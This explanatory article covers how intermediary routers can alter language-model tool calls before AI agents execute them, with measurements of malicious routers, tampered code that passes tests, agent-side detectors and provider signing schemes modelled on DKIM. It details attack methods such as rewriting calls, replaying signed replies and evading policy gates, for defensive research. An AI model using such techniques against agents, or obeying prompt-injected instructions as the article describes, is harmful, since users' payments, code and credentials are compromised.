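# Authenticating model replies to AI agents: signed responses, attestation, and the link to executed actions

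## Why can an agent not tell whether a model's reply was altered?

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model requests, such as running a command, editing a file or making a payment. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and its replies reach the agent over a network. Authenticating a reply means confirming that it came from that provider and that nobody changed it on the way. Agents today rely on the encrypted connection for this, but many connections end at an intermediary rather than at the provider.

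Nearly all the research on the problem dates from 2026. Most of it is preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and individual Internet-Drafts. Anyone may submit these drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, and they carry no endorsement from it.

### From prompt to action

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a bill of 100 to a supplier, A. The agent sends the provider the instruction, the conversation so far and a description of each tool the agent can use. Each description includes a schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments and their types. Here the only tool is `transfer`, which takes a number called `amount` and a text string called `to`.

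The model cannot move the money. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, a model never runs anything on its own: it emits a structured request, and other code performs the operation. That structured request is the tool call. It has an identifier, the name of the tool and an input that fits the schema, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. Written in shorthand, the reply in the example contains this:

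`transfer(amount=100, to="A")`

The agent reads the call, runs its own function of that name with those arguments, and sends the result back to the model in a new request, along with the earlier messages. The cycle repeats until the model returns a reply with no further call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle. Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers, so their work is usually done by the time the reply arrives. The problem is with the calls that the agent runs itself, which make up most of the traffic, according to Anthropic.

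If someone changes one character of the reply, the agent could receive `transfer(amount=100, to="B")`. The reply is still valid JSON, the text format used for these calls. The tool exists, the amount is a number and the recipient is text, so the call passes the schema check and the agent pays B. A schema can reject a call whose amount is not a number, but it cannot show which of two well-formed calls the model produced.

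*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a reply as *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the prose that a person reads and *c* is the part that the agent executes. Before computing exec(*c*), the agent should check that auth<sub>S</sub>(*c*) = 1, meaning that the model *S* produced *c*. It cannot check this because providers attach nothing to the reply that would allow it. The agent therefore executes any altered *c′* that fits the schema, just as it would have executed *c*.

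The rest of the conversation may not expose the change either. An attacker who can rewrite the call can also rewrite the text around it. The agent's next request repeats the conversation so far and passes through the same attacker, who could put "A" back before the model sees the history. Luo and colleagues assume an attacker like this, who can replace messages in both directions.

### Why agents use routers

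A router is the party best placed to alter a reply, because it forwards requests and replies between agent and provider. It is also called a relay, proxy or gateway. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The router checks a credential that it has issued to the agent, picks one of the accounts it manages with providers and attaches that account's credential to the request. It then forwards the request, passes the reply back and records how many tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) the exchange used. Connecting an agent to a router usually requires changing only the web address to which the agent sends its requests.

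People route requests to models through intermediaries for ordinary reasons. OpenRouter, a commercial service, offers hundreds of models through a single address, switches to a fallback automatically and picks the most cost-effective option for each request. LiteLLM, open-source software that an organisation can host itself, gives one interface to more than 100 models (*Getting Started*). Companies often want control. According to Anthropic's guidance on gateways for its coding agent Claude Code, a company can keep the provider's key on a server, give developers lesser credentials, track usage by team, enforce budgets and log every request. Other customers want access they could not otherwise get or afford. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists lower prices, convenient payment and models that are unavailable in the user's region.

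It is hard to say how many agents run through routers. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter and found 25 interactive agents or front ends for which a custom address would make sense. Of those, 23 accept a custom address or the user's own credentials. The sample comes from one router's customers, and the count includes agents that can use a router of the user's choosing, whether or not they do. Still, it shows that agent developers treat the arrangement as normal.

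### Two encrypted connections and the gap between them

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, encrypts a connection, detects changes to the data in transit and lets the client use a certificate to check that it has reached the server it asked for. With a router in the path, there are two such connections, one from the client to the router and a separate one from the router to the origin. *SEAT Proxies* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft, describes this arrangement for intermediaries of this type in general.

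The provider encrypts the payment reply, `transfer(amount=100, to="A")`, for the router. The router decrypts it and briefly holds it as plain text in memory. The router then encrypts a reply for the agent, but TLS does not require it to be the same reply. The agent checks its connection and confirms that it is talking to the router and that nobody has changed the data since the router sent it. Both are true even if the call now names B as the recipient.

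In the classic attack on an encrypted connection, an outsider has to break a cipher or forge a certificate. The router needs to do neither, because the user gave it a position where it holds the plain text. Stricter use of TLS does not help either. With certificate pinning, for example, the client accepts only one particular certificate, but that certificate belongs to the router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a software developer's blog post, quotes the leading measurement paper's point that pinning authenticates the router the client chose but does not establish whether the router preserved the reply.

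*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9 of 428 routers injected malicious code and that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between client and model. Routers also form chains. In an example Crosley takes from the paper, a developer buys access from a reseller on the marketplace Taobao, who uses an aggregator. The aggregator goes through OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company hosting the model. Every party in the chain can read and change the traffic, but the agent's configuration names only the reseller.

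Luo and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the architecture and would remain even if every router were honest. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* also treats it as a structural problem that detection alone cannot solve. Encrypting the whole exchange between agent and provider would prevent the router from reading or changing messages, but it would also hide the fields the router needs to choose a provider and an account. Luo and colleagues conclude that a workable defence has to separate permission to read a message from permission to change it, which users now grant together.

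Honest routers also change replies. They convert formats, serve stored answers and fall back to another model, and Wu and colleagues count all of these as normal operation where the user has accepted them. LiteLLM, for example, returns every provider's output in OpenAI's format, so a reply from an Anthropic model reaches the agent as a different string of characters from the one Anthropic sent. An agent that rejected every changed reply would therefore reject many legitimate ones.

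### What a direct connection proves

Without a router, the agent's TLS connection runs directly to the provider's server. The certificate identifies the provider, and the integrity check on each piece of data shows that nobody outside the connection altered it. Luo and colleagues call this implicit provenance. TLS authenticates only the provider's server, so the agent has to trust the company about what happens behind it, including the choice of model. Their claim that the field the agent runs is necessarily the one the model produced is therefore slightly too strong.

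A connection can also be less direct than it looks. Some organisations inspect their staff's encrypted traffic. *SEAT Proxies* notes that the device is then connected to equipment the organisation manages, not to the remote service. Large platform vendors publish lists of addresses that customers must exempt from such inspection.

Even with a truly direct TLS connection to the provider, the agent cannot prove to anyone else what the model replied. The server proves its identity with a signature during the opening handshake, but that signature covers only the session setup, not the replies that follow. Secret keys shared by the two ends protect the replies. The agent can be sure that a reply came from the provider because it knows that it did not write the reply itself. An auditor cannot know this, because whoever operates the agent could have used the same keys to fabricate the record. If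 the payment to B is disputed, the operator's saved transcript is evidence only to someone who trusts the operator. A separate payment service that receives the call from the agent cannot verify the reply either, because it took no part in the TLS session.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

The proposed remedies use a few cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. It is infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. Changing "A" to "B" in the payment call produces an entirely different hash. But sending a bare hash with the reply would not protect it, because the router could alter the call and compute a new hash.

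A digital signature closes that loophole. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the public key can check it, including the auditor in the payment dispute. The verifier is the component that checks the signature for the agent before anything runs. It has to get the public key through a channel the router does not control. Otherwise, the router can supply its own public key and sign the altered reply with the matching private key.

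A signature covers exact bytes, so it breaks even if an honest router only reformats the message. The objects `{"amount":100,"to":"A"}` and `{"to":"A", "amount":100}` describe the same payment, but their hashes differ. Canonicalization converts data to one standard form before hashing, for instance by sorting keys and removing optional spaces. If the signer and verifier both do this, harmless reformatting no longer breaks the signature, but changing the recipient still does.

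A valid signature does not show that a message is new. A router could replay the signed order to pay A, either by delivering it again next week or by offering it as the answer to a different question. The usual defences are a nonce and request binding. A nonce is a fresh random value that the agent sends and expects to find in the signed reply. With request binding, the signer includes a hash of the request in what it signs. This also exposes a router that leaves the reply unchanged but rewrites the user's prompt to name B before the model sees it.

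Remote attestation provides evidence about a program instead of a message. It relies on an enclave, an area that the processor isolates so that even the machine's operator can neither read nor change the code and data inside. The hardware hashes the program image in the enclave and signs a statement containing this hash, called the measurement. A remote client can check the statement against the measurement it expects, and some designs use this check to constrain the router itself. Xie and colleagues stress that attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is benign. The measurement is informative only if somebody has audited the source code and others can rebuild the identical program from it.

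### Four questions about a reply

"Is this reply authentic?" can mean several things, and a technique that settles one of them may have no bearing on another.

| Question | How it could go wrong with the payment |
|---|---|
| Who sent the reply? | The router invents a reply and never contacts the provider. |
| Did it change on the way? | The provider's reply names A, and the agent receives one that names B. |
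| Which model produced it? | The reply arrives intact, but a cheaper model wrote it than the one the agent requested. |
| Does the executed action match it? | The verifier approves a call naming A, and a later piece of software pays B. |

A provider's signature over the tool call would show where the call came from and whether it had been changed, but would not by itself identify the model. A router can ask a provider for a cheap model while charging for an expensive one, and the signature on the cheap model's reply would still be genuine. Judging the model from its answers is also unreliable. Wu and colleagues compared routers' answers with official ones and caution that such a comparison cannot identify the model that ran, because altered instructions, different settings and stored replies also affect accuracy.

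The agent's side of the network has to check that the action matches the reply. Between the verifier and the bank, a plug-in may fill in missing arguments, a queue may retry failed payments, or a second program may parse the call differently. Any of these could change the payment after the signature has been verified, without the provider's involvement.

The four questions don't cover whether the action is wise or safe. Suppose the bill contains a hidden instruction to pay B (an attack known as prompt injection) and the model complies. The provider sent the reply, nobody altered it, the requested model wrote it and the agent carried it out exactly, so all four checks succeed even though the money goes to a thief. Xie and colleagues therefore leave out of scope both a dishonest provider and a model that issues a harmful call of its own accord. Spending limits, restrictions on what a tool may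 do and human approval address that danger, and an agent needs them just as much when its replies are authenticated.

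## How often are replies altered, and can the agent detect it alone?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of model replies routers alter in ordinary use. The nearest figure is for the share of routers that alter replies. Liu and colleagues caught nine of 428 routers, about 2%, inserting malicious code into tool calls. It is unknown how many replies those nine altered for their customers.

### Testing 428 routers

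The team bought access to 28 routers from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted storefronts. It collected another 400 free routers from public communities. Crosley, who works from the paper's full text, describes the tests. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from harmful commands. The agent performed randomly selected tasks that normally lead to shell commands, package installations and file changes. The sandbox executed every tool call that came back and recorded unexpected network connections, changed files and unusual processes. A separate analysis agent classified the suspicious runs as benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

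A router counted as injecting code only if it turned a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled, so a router that only reformatted replies did not count. One of the 28 paid routers and eight of the 400 free ones met this definition. Two of those eight injected code only under certain conditions, and one of the two did so only when the agent appeared to be running commands without asking its user first.

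The researchers also sent secrets through the routers as bait. Someone later used the Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials sent through 17 of the free routers, and one free router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50 after receiving its private key. None of the paid routers used the bait. This kind of theft doesn't change the reply, and the victim learns of it only when the thief uses the stolen secret, so other routers may have kept credentials without using them. Authenticating replies doesn't prevent this theft, because the secret leaks from the request before the provider answers.

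### What the sample says about reputable routers

The 2% describes a cheap and loosely supervised part of the market, so applying it to an established commercial service or a company's own gateway would be a guess. Liu and colleagues mention LiteLLM and OpenRouter as background but did not test either. Two open-source templates account for most of the free routers, and most of the sample comes from Chinese-language markets and communities. The researchers left out routers that companies run for their own staff or offer by invitation.

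The figures also don't show whether paying for access makes tampering less likely. Tampering was found in one of the 28 paid routers (3.6%), compared with 2% of the free ones. Even if those 28 were a random sample of the paid market, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 18%.

The count of nine is a minimum for the routers in the sample. Xie and colleagues point out that a router that waits for a trigger may behave well throughout an auditor's finite set of probes. A clean test therefore shows only that the router behaved well during the test. A customer who tries a router for an afternoon before trusting it with real work learns even less than the researchers, who used a sandbox to monitor every command.

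### How an honest router can be taken over

Even an honest operator's router can pass traffic to someone else or fall under an outsider's control. To test this, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people then generated 100 million tokens with it, and the researchers could see more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They could not always tell from the provider's logs whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of relays had reused the key.

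For the second experiment, the team set up decoy relays with weak passwords or known flaws, spread over 20 domains and 20 network addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. Other people then built them into working relay chains, which sent 440 Codex sessions and 99 credentials through the decoys. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already executing tool calls without asking for approval. None of the users could see that a relay further along their chain was a decoy.

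Established software can be compromised too. On 24 March 2026 someone bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded two malicious versions of the gateway to PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. In both versions, malicious code in the file that runs the gateway appeared to collect passwords, server login keys and cloud credentials and send them to a domain that used LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the project. The company's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, and its hosted service were unaffected. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* report that the company and an outside firm, Veria Labs, also checked the last 20 versions and found no sign of compromise.

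Accounts of the cause differ. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in its build process. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, also considers that route likely and names the group TeamPCP as the attacker. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* and Liu and colleagues' paper instead describe "dependency confusion", in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one. That explanation does not fit LiteLLM's account, in which the attackers uploaded straight to PyPI under a stolen identity. LiteLLM also describes a program that stole credentials and does not mention altered replies. The incident is evidence that an outsider can get code running inside an honest operator's router, where replies are in plain text, but not that anyone has used LiteLLM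 to change them.

Later in the year researchers disclosed flaws that would have given an ordinary user of the gateway similar power. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports two found by the security company Check Point. In one, a missing permission check let anyone with an account take over the gateway and run code on it. The other exposed the gateway's stored provider keys. Both affect versions older than 1.83.9, which came out in April. Crosley describes a further flaw, fixed in August, that let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to a destination they chose. None of these reports describes an actual attack. An agent cannot tell which version its router is running, so it cannot know whether the fixes are installed.

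### Altered code that passes its tests

Luo and colleagues tested whether a developer could notice tampering from its results. (Their preprint first appeared in May 2026 under another title.) They altered replies themselves on an isolated copy of new-api, a popular open-source router. They used five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The main experiment used real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites, taken from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An agent had to fix each bug, and public tests checked whether the fix worked. The researchers added a security check that neither the agent nor a developer would see. Their router changed part of the model's fix in a way meant to introduce a security weakness but keep the code working. Twelve of the 18 bugs left room for such a change, which gave 60 instances over the five models. The researchers repeated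 the experiment with 100 programming problems per model from the APPS collection.

| Replies | Django: public tests passed | Django: hidden check failed | APPS: public tests passed | APPS: test-passing solutions with the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| Altered by the router | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

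The public tests passed almost as often as before, so a developer relying on them would have had little reason to suspect a problem. In a case study with Claude Code, changing one line in a correct fix reopened a hole that lets attackers plant scripts in a web page. With each of the five models, all the unit tests passed and the agent reported that it had verified the fix.

The Django result is weaker than Luo and colleagues suggest in their preprint's introduction. They write that the hidden check failed in 69.0% of cases with the public tests still passing. But the public tests passed in only 51.7% of the altered runs, so some of the 69.0% must have failed them. Based on the table's figures, between 21% and 52% of instances passed the public tests and failed the hidden check, the combination that would mislead a developer. The APPS figure does not have this problem, because it counts only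 solutions that passed. The 69.0% also doesn't correspond to any whole number of instances out of 60. It does correspond to 40 out of 58, and the team later used 58 altered Django replies to test detectors. Some percentages in the text differ from those in the table. All the headline rates come from single runs, so a repeat could shift them, particularly on Django.

The effect extends beyond code. On Agent Security Bench, where agents play ten professional roles, altering one field redirected the agent on 89.1% of tasks. The rate ranged from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5. Direct prompt injection had a 42.6% success rate on the same benchmark, but Luo and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the two attacks. Prompt injection works only if it changes the model's output, whereas the router alters the reply after the model has finished, so better safety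 training would not prevent the alteration.

On AgentDojo, another benchmark, the altered replies redirected the agent in 72.5% of cases. The agent still completed 50.3% of the users' own tasks, compared with 11.4% under prompt injection. A user who gets the result they asked for is less likely to check whether the agent did anything else.

### Checks on the agent's side

An agent can inspect each tool call before executing it, without any help from the provider. Three teams have tested such checks.

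Liu and colleagues tried three defenses. A policy gate blocks shell commands that download from websites or install packages, unless the website or package is on an approved list. Anomaly screening scores each call on features such as risky shell patterns and flags the unusual ones. An append-only log, whose existing entries the software cannot change, stores the request, the reply and a hash of the reply, at about 1.26 kilobytes an entry. The log doesn't block anything, but it helps an investigator work out afterwards which sessions a bad router touched. It holds only what the agent received, not what the provider sent. Crosley, who reports the results from the full paper, notes that they all come from synthetic data generated by the researchers' own scripts.

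In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested complete agents. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, split equally among code execution, deliberately faulty code, data theft and attacks through software dependencies. They recorded the provider's replies for three tasks from SWE-bench Lite and played them back to the agent with one malicious call inserted, so that any difference in behaviour came from the insertion. They ran each configuration 1,200 times, once for each combination of call and task, but these runs covered only three tasks.

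| Check | Altered calls stopped or flagged | Effect on legitimate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gate (Liu and colleagues) | 100%, but 0% once the attacker knew the rules | 1.0% wrongly blocked |
| Anomaly screening (Liu and colleagues) | 89.0% of plain alterations, about 50% of evasive ones | 6.7% wrongly flagged |
| Agents' built-in permission modes (Fu and colleagues) | 0% | Not reported |
| Allowlist of websites and packages (Fu and colleagues) | 30.8% to 44.1% | 29.7% to 43.9% of blocked calls were legitimate |
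| Review by another model (Fu and colleagues) | 39.1% to 64.4% | 9.0% to 53.2% of blocked calls were legitimate |
| Best content detector (Luo and colleagues) | 30% on APPS, 9% on Django | Limit of 5% wrongly flagged |

The last column mixes two measures. A false-positive rate is the share of legitimate calls that a check stops. Fu and colleagues instead report the share of stopped calls that were legitimate. That share depends on how many malicious calls the experiment contains, and their experiment contained far more than normal traffic would.

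When alterations are rare, most alarms are false. If a router alters one call in 1,000, anomaly screening at Liu and colleagues' setting would flag about 67 of the other 999 and would probably catch the altered one. A person who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may well dismiss the real one. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% cuts detection of plain alterations from 89.0% to 43.5%.

The gate and the allowlist work in almost the same way, but the gate scored perfectly and the allowlist poorly because they were tested on different attacks. Liu and colleagues tested the gate on downloads and package installations, which it looks for. Many of Fu and colleagues' malicious calls involve neither. A quarter of them write faulty code, which a list of approved websites cannot catch. The gate is still worth having. Its false alarms all came from legitimate download sites missing from the list,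 which an administrator can add, and Liu and colleagues consider it the strongest control that users can deploy immediately. They also caution that it filters out obvious attacks but will not stop an attacker who has studied it.

Fu and colleagues' 0% for built-in permission modes covers ten configurations of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, including restrictive ones. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, which could not stop a call that came from the router. Modes with automatic review also failed, and their review requests travelled through the same router. The researchers excluded Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, because they wanted to measure automated behaviour. A careful person might have refused some of these calls. But the 401 unattended sessions on Liu and colleagues' decoys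 suggest that, at least among users of cheap relays, there is often nobody present to approve actions.

Fu and colleagues connected the reviewing model directly to its provider. This protects the reviewer's verdict, but many people use a router because they lack a direct connection, and anyone who has one could also use it for the agent's own requests. Even with a direct connection, the best reviewer missed more than a third of the malicious calls. Calls that edited an existing file, which made up 49 of the 400 samples, never triggered a review.

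Luo and colleagues tested several existing detectors on their altered code, capping false alarms at 5%. A perplexity filter, which measures how improbable text is according to a language model, did best. A classifier trained to spot prompt injection caught 2% of the APPS cases and 9% of the Django ones, and a fixed set of policy rules caught none. They also tested, on AgentDojo, a defence called CaMeL, which separates an agent's privileges so that untrusted data cannot steer it. CaMeL cut the attack's success rate to about 15%, but average completion of the users' tasks fell from 87.2% to 37.9%, and the attack's success rate rose back to 50.1% after a single adaptation.

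### Why inspecting content cannot establish origin

Better detectors would improve these numbers, but a detector that checks only what the agent received cannot always be right. In the earlier payment example, suppose the supplier has changed its bank account, and the model has read the notice and correctly returns `transfer(amount=100, to="B")`. Now suppose instead that the model returns a call naming A and the router changes it to B. If the router also adjusts the surrounding text, the agent receives the same characters in both cases. The detector must then give the same verdict in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

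A detector can still work with probabilities. Write *c′* for the call that arrives. By Bayes' rule,

odds that *c′* is altered = (prior odds of tampering) × P(*c′* | router wrote it) / P(*c′* | model wrote it).

The fraction on the right is large, and detectors do well, when the model would hardly ever produce such a call, for example one that downloads a program from an unknown website while fixing a spelling mistake. The fraction is small when the model might reasonably have written the altered call, and the weakened Django fixes were close to that. Programmers and models often write insecure code by accident, and the hidden check also failed in 10.5% of the honest runs. A reviewer who finds the flaw in such a fix therefore learns something useful about the code but has little evidence of whether the model or an attacker wrote it.

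Luo and colleagues' data do not quite support their stronger claim that tampered replies are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. Model Equality Testing, a statistical test of whether an interface serves the advertised model, flagged 54.2% of the tampered runs at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. They also accept that a monitor tuned to a particular codebase can detect some of the edits. Evidence like this could persuade a customer to stop using a router, but an agent cannot use it to decide whether to run the call it has just received, because the test works on a collection of replies and misses about half the tampered runs.

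To tell the two payments apart, the agent needs evidence of what the provider sent, in a form the router cannot forge. More computing power or a better reviewer on the agent's side will not supply that evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that providers sign their replies, and Luo and colleagues built a working version, called sign-c, that signs the part the agent executes.

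## How would a provider sign replies the way email is signed?

Luo and colleagues modelled sign-c on DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the system that mail servers use to sign email. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues also compare their own proposal to DKIM. Email has a similar weakness, because a message passes through servers that neither the writer nor the reader runs, and any of those servers can change it. The basic mail protocol also lets a sender put any address on the "From" line.

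### How mail servers sign and check a message

Suppose supplier A emails its bill from the domain `a.example`. RFC 6376 is the standard for DKIM (RFCs are the IETF's published specifications). Under it, the supplier's and the customer's mail servers go through these steps:

1. The sending server canonicalizes the body, hashes it and writes the hash into a new header called `DKIM-Signature`.
2. It lists the other headers it wants to protect, such as the subject and the date. The list must include "From".
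3. It adds its domain and a selector, which is a label for one of the domain's keys.
4. It signs the listed headers together with the `DKIM-Signature` header itself, leaving the signature's own place blank, and then fills in the signature.
5. The receiving server uses the domain and selector to find the public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names. It checks the signature, then hashes the body it received and compares the result with the signed hash.

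The header and the matching DNS record look like this:

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; c=relaxed/relaxed;
    d=a.example; s=aug26; h=from:to:subject:date;
    bh=(hash of the body); b=(signature)

aug26._domainkey.a.example  TXT  "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=(public key)"
```

If a server along the way changes the account number on the bill, the body no longer matches the hash in `bh`. If the server also changes `bh`, the signature fails verification. The server cannot substitute its own key, because only whoever manages `a.example` can edit that domain's DNS records.

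DKIM alone leaves room for fraud. The domain in `d` doesn't have to match the "From" line, so a thief who owns `b.example` can send a bill that appears to come from A and carries a valid signature from `b.example`. The receiving server also can't determine whether A signs all its mail, so a missing signature is only weak evidence of forgery. RFC 6376 advises receivers to treat a message with a broken signature like one that has none.

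Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF, RFC 7208), a domain lists in DNS the servers that may send its mail, and the receiver checks whether the machine connecting to it is on the list. SPF doesn't protect the message's content, and it often fails when someone forwards a message, because the forwarding server is not on the original sender's list.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance, RFC 7489) ties these checks to the address the reader sees. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the "From" line. The domain's owner publishes a policy in DNS that asks receivers to deliver failing messages anyway, quarantine them or reject them. The thief's bill fails because `b.example` does not match `a.example`.

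### Where the comparison with model replies breaks down

A router resembles a relaying mail server, and a provider could sign its replies without the router's help. The resemblance is weaker for honest changes, old messages and failed checks.

A mailing list often adds its name to the subject line and a footer to the body. These honest changes break the sender's DKIM signature, and if the sender's DMARC policy is "reject", the members' servers may turn away a genuine message. DKIM can sign only the first part of a body, which tolerates a footer but also lets an attacker add text. Routers that convert replies from one provider's format to another's would also break signatures, and an attacker who could add to a signed reply might append a second tool call.

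Replay is a nuisance in email. A spammer can obtain one message signed by a reputable mail service and send copies to thousands of people. Each copy passes the DKIM check because DKIM doesn't sign the delivery address, which mail servers exchange separately from the message. For an agent, replaying an old order to pay A could mean paying the bill twice. But an agent can prevent replay more easily than a mail server can, because a model's reply, unlike email, answers a request, and that request can carry a nonce.

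Signed email and signed agent replies differ most in what happens after a failed check. A mail server can put a doubtful message in the spam folder for a person to judge, but an agent's verifier has to decide before the action runs, often with nobody watching. If the verifier followed DKIM's advice and treated a broken signature as no signature, a router could alter a payment and get it through by leaving the old signature in place. An agent therefore needs a stricter rule than email's, although Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, writes that email solved a structurally identical problem.

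A strict rule is also more practical for agents than for email. A mail server receives messages from unfamiliar domains, and its operator can't tell in advance which of them sign. An agent's owner chooses a few providers, so the verifier can store their keys and policies before the first reply arrives.

### The signed envelope for the payment

Crosley, working from the full text of Liu and colleagues' paper, lists five fields that the provider would sign.

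| Field | Value in the payment | What signing it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The model the provider names | Relabelling a cheap model's reply as an expensive one's |
| Tool name | `transfer` | Turning one action into another |
| Tool arguments | 100 and "A" | Changing the amount or the recipient |
| Finish reason | The model stopped to have a tool run | Making the agent stop early or carry on |
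| Client nonce | A random value the agent sent | Presenting an old reply as a new one |

Written out with illustrative names and values, the envelope for the payment could be:

```
{
  "model": "example-model-2026-08",
  "tool": "transfer",
  "arguments": {"amount": 100, "to": "A"},
  "finish_reason": "tool_use",
  "nonce": "f3Q9xT7mLw2c"
}
signing key: aug26
signature:   (provider's signature over the five fields)
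```

The line that names the key is an addition. Like DKIM's selector, it would let the provider use more than one key.

If the router changes "A" to "B", the signature fails. If it delivers last week's order instead, the signature is valid but the nonce is wrong. Deleting the nonce from the request also fails, because the provider then signs a reply without the value the verifier expects.

However, the five fields do not include a hash of the request, so a router could keep the nonce, rewrite the prompt to name B and get a genuine signature on the resulting call. Sign-c closes this gap with request binding, which means its signature covers a session identifier, a turn number and hashes of the request and the part of the reply that the agent executes.

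### Flores's seal and register

The most detailed attempt to apply the whole email system to model replies is a pair of Internet-Drafts from August 2026. Flores (2026) posted the first, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, on 3 August. A substantially changed draft replaced it four days later, renamed the Accountable Inference Reputation Protocol (AIRP) because another author's draft was already using the acronym AIDP.

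The IETF lists Flores's first draft as an individual submission with no publication stream. AIRP is also an individual draft, and the intended status on its first page, "Standards Track", is only the author's aim. The version of 7 August, which appears to be the latest, expires on 8 February 2027.

Each piece of the design corresponds to a piece of email authentication:

- **The seal, modelled on DKIM,** is a provider's signature over a reply and facts about it, including the provider's name, the model's name and the time. The provider sends it in a header or, for a streamed reply, in a final event at the end of the stream.
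- **The register, modelled on SPF,** is a signed list of providers. A provider's entry gives the addresses that may serve its models, the models it offers and its public keys. Flores calls the party that publishes and signs the list the registrar.
- **The sealing policy, modelled on DMARC,** is either "all" or "none". A provider that declares "all" promises to seal every reply, so a reply without a seal fails.

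The provider also publishes a DNS record under its own domain. This record points to its entry in the register and repeats the policy.

In Flores's scheme, the verifier for the payment looks up the entry for the provider named in its own settings. It must not use the seal to choose the entry, because a router could then register as a provider, sign the call naming B with its own key and produce a valid seal. DMARC blocks the equivalent trick in email by comparing the signing domain with the "From" line. The verifier then checks the seal's age and signature and compares the provider and model names with the entry. It takes the signature algorithm from the registered key instead of the seal, so an attacker cannot choose a weaker one.

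The changes between the two drafts show how hard the details are to get right.

| Point | AIDP, 3 August | AIRP, 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| What the seal covers | The assistant's text only | The whole body of an ordinary reply; stated parts of a streamed one |
| Link to the request | None | A random identifier from the client and a hash of the request |
| A validly sealed reply that came through a router | Fails | Passes, with a note that it was relayed |
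| Oldest acceptable seal (recommended) | One hour | Five minutes |
| Effect of retiring a key | Earlier seals fail too | Earlier seals remain valid |

The first version would have been little use to an agent behind a router. Like SPF, it rejected any reply from an address not on the provider's list, so every reply forwarded by an unlisted router would have failed. It also left tool calls unsigned. AIRP accepts relayed replies so that customers can see when a router has quietly used a cheaper model, because the provider's genuine seal on the reply includes that model's name.

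AIRP still has a serious gap for agents, because the seal on a streamed reply may not cover tool-call arguments. A provider must publish a description of which parts of the stream the seal covers. Flores supplies ready-made descriptions for the two most widely used formats, but both cover only the assistant's text. A router could therefore change "A" to "B" in a streamed payment call without invalidating the seal. To prevent this, a provider could publish its own description that includes the arguments.

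AIRP is also too lenient about altered requests to be safe for payments. If the request hash doesn't match, the verifier must report this but doesn't have to refuse the reply. Flores allows this because legitimate routers often add system instructions or other context. A router that rewrote the prompt to name B would therefore cause only a warning, whereas sign-c rejects the reply. AIRP also doesn't specify what software should do when a reply fails verification, so the agent's developer would have to add a rule that payment calls from such replies don't run.

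Open-source code exists for AIRP's checks, with a mock provider and two demonstration domains. The code does not yet sign or verify the preliminary seal that AIRP requires at the start of a stream. No working register or registrar exists, and Flores knows of no provider that signs its replies.

### Why not use HTTP Message Signatures?

An existing web standard, RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*, defines how to sign requests and responses sent over the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), which agents and providers use to communicate. The signer lists the parts to protect, such as particular headers or the status code, builds a standard text from them and signs it. The list cannot include the body, so the signer protects the body by putting a hash of it in the `Content-Digest` header and signing that header.

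The standard lets a signature include a key identifier, an algorithm, a creation time and a nonce. A response's signature can also cover parts of the request it answers, including the request's `Content-Digest`. A provider could therefore sign the payment reply and tie it to the agent's request without a new signature format.

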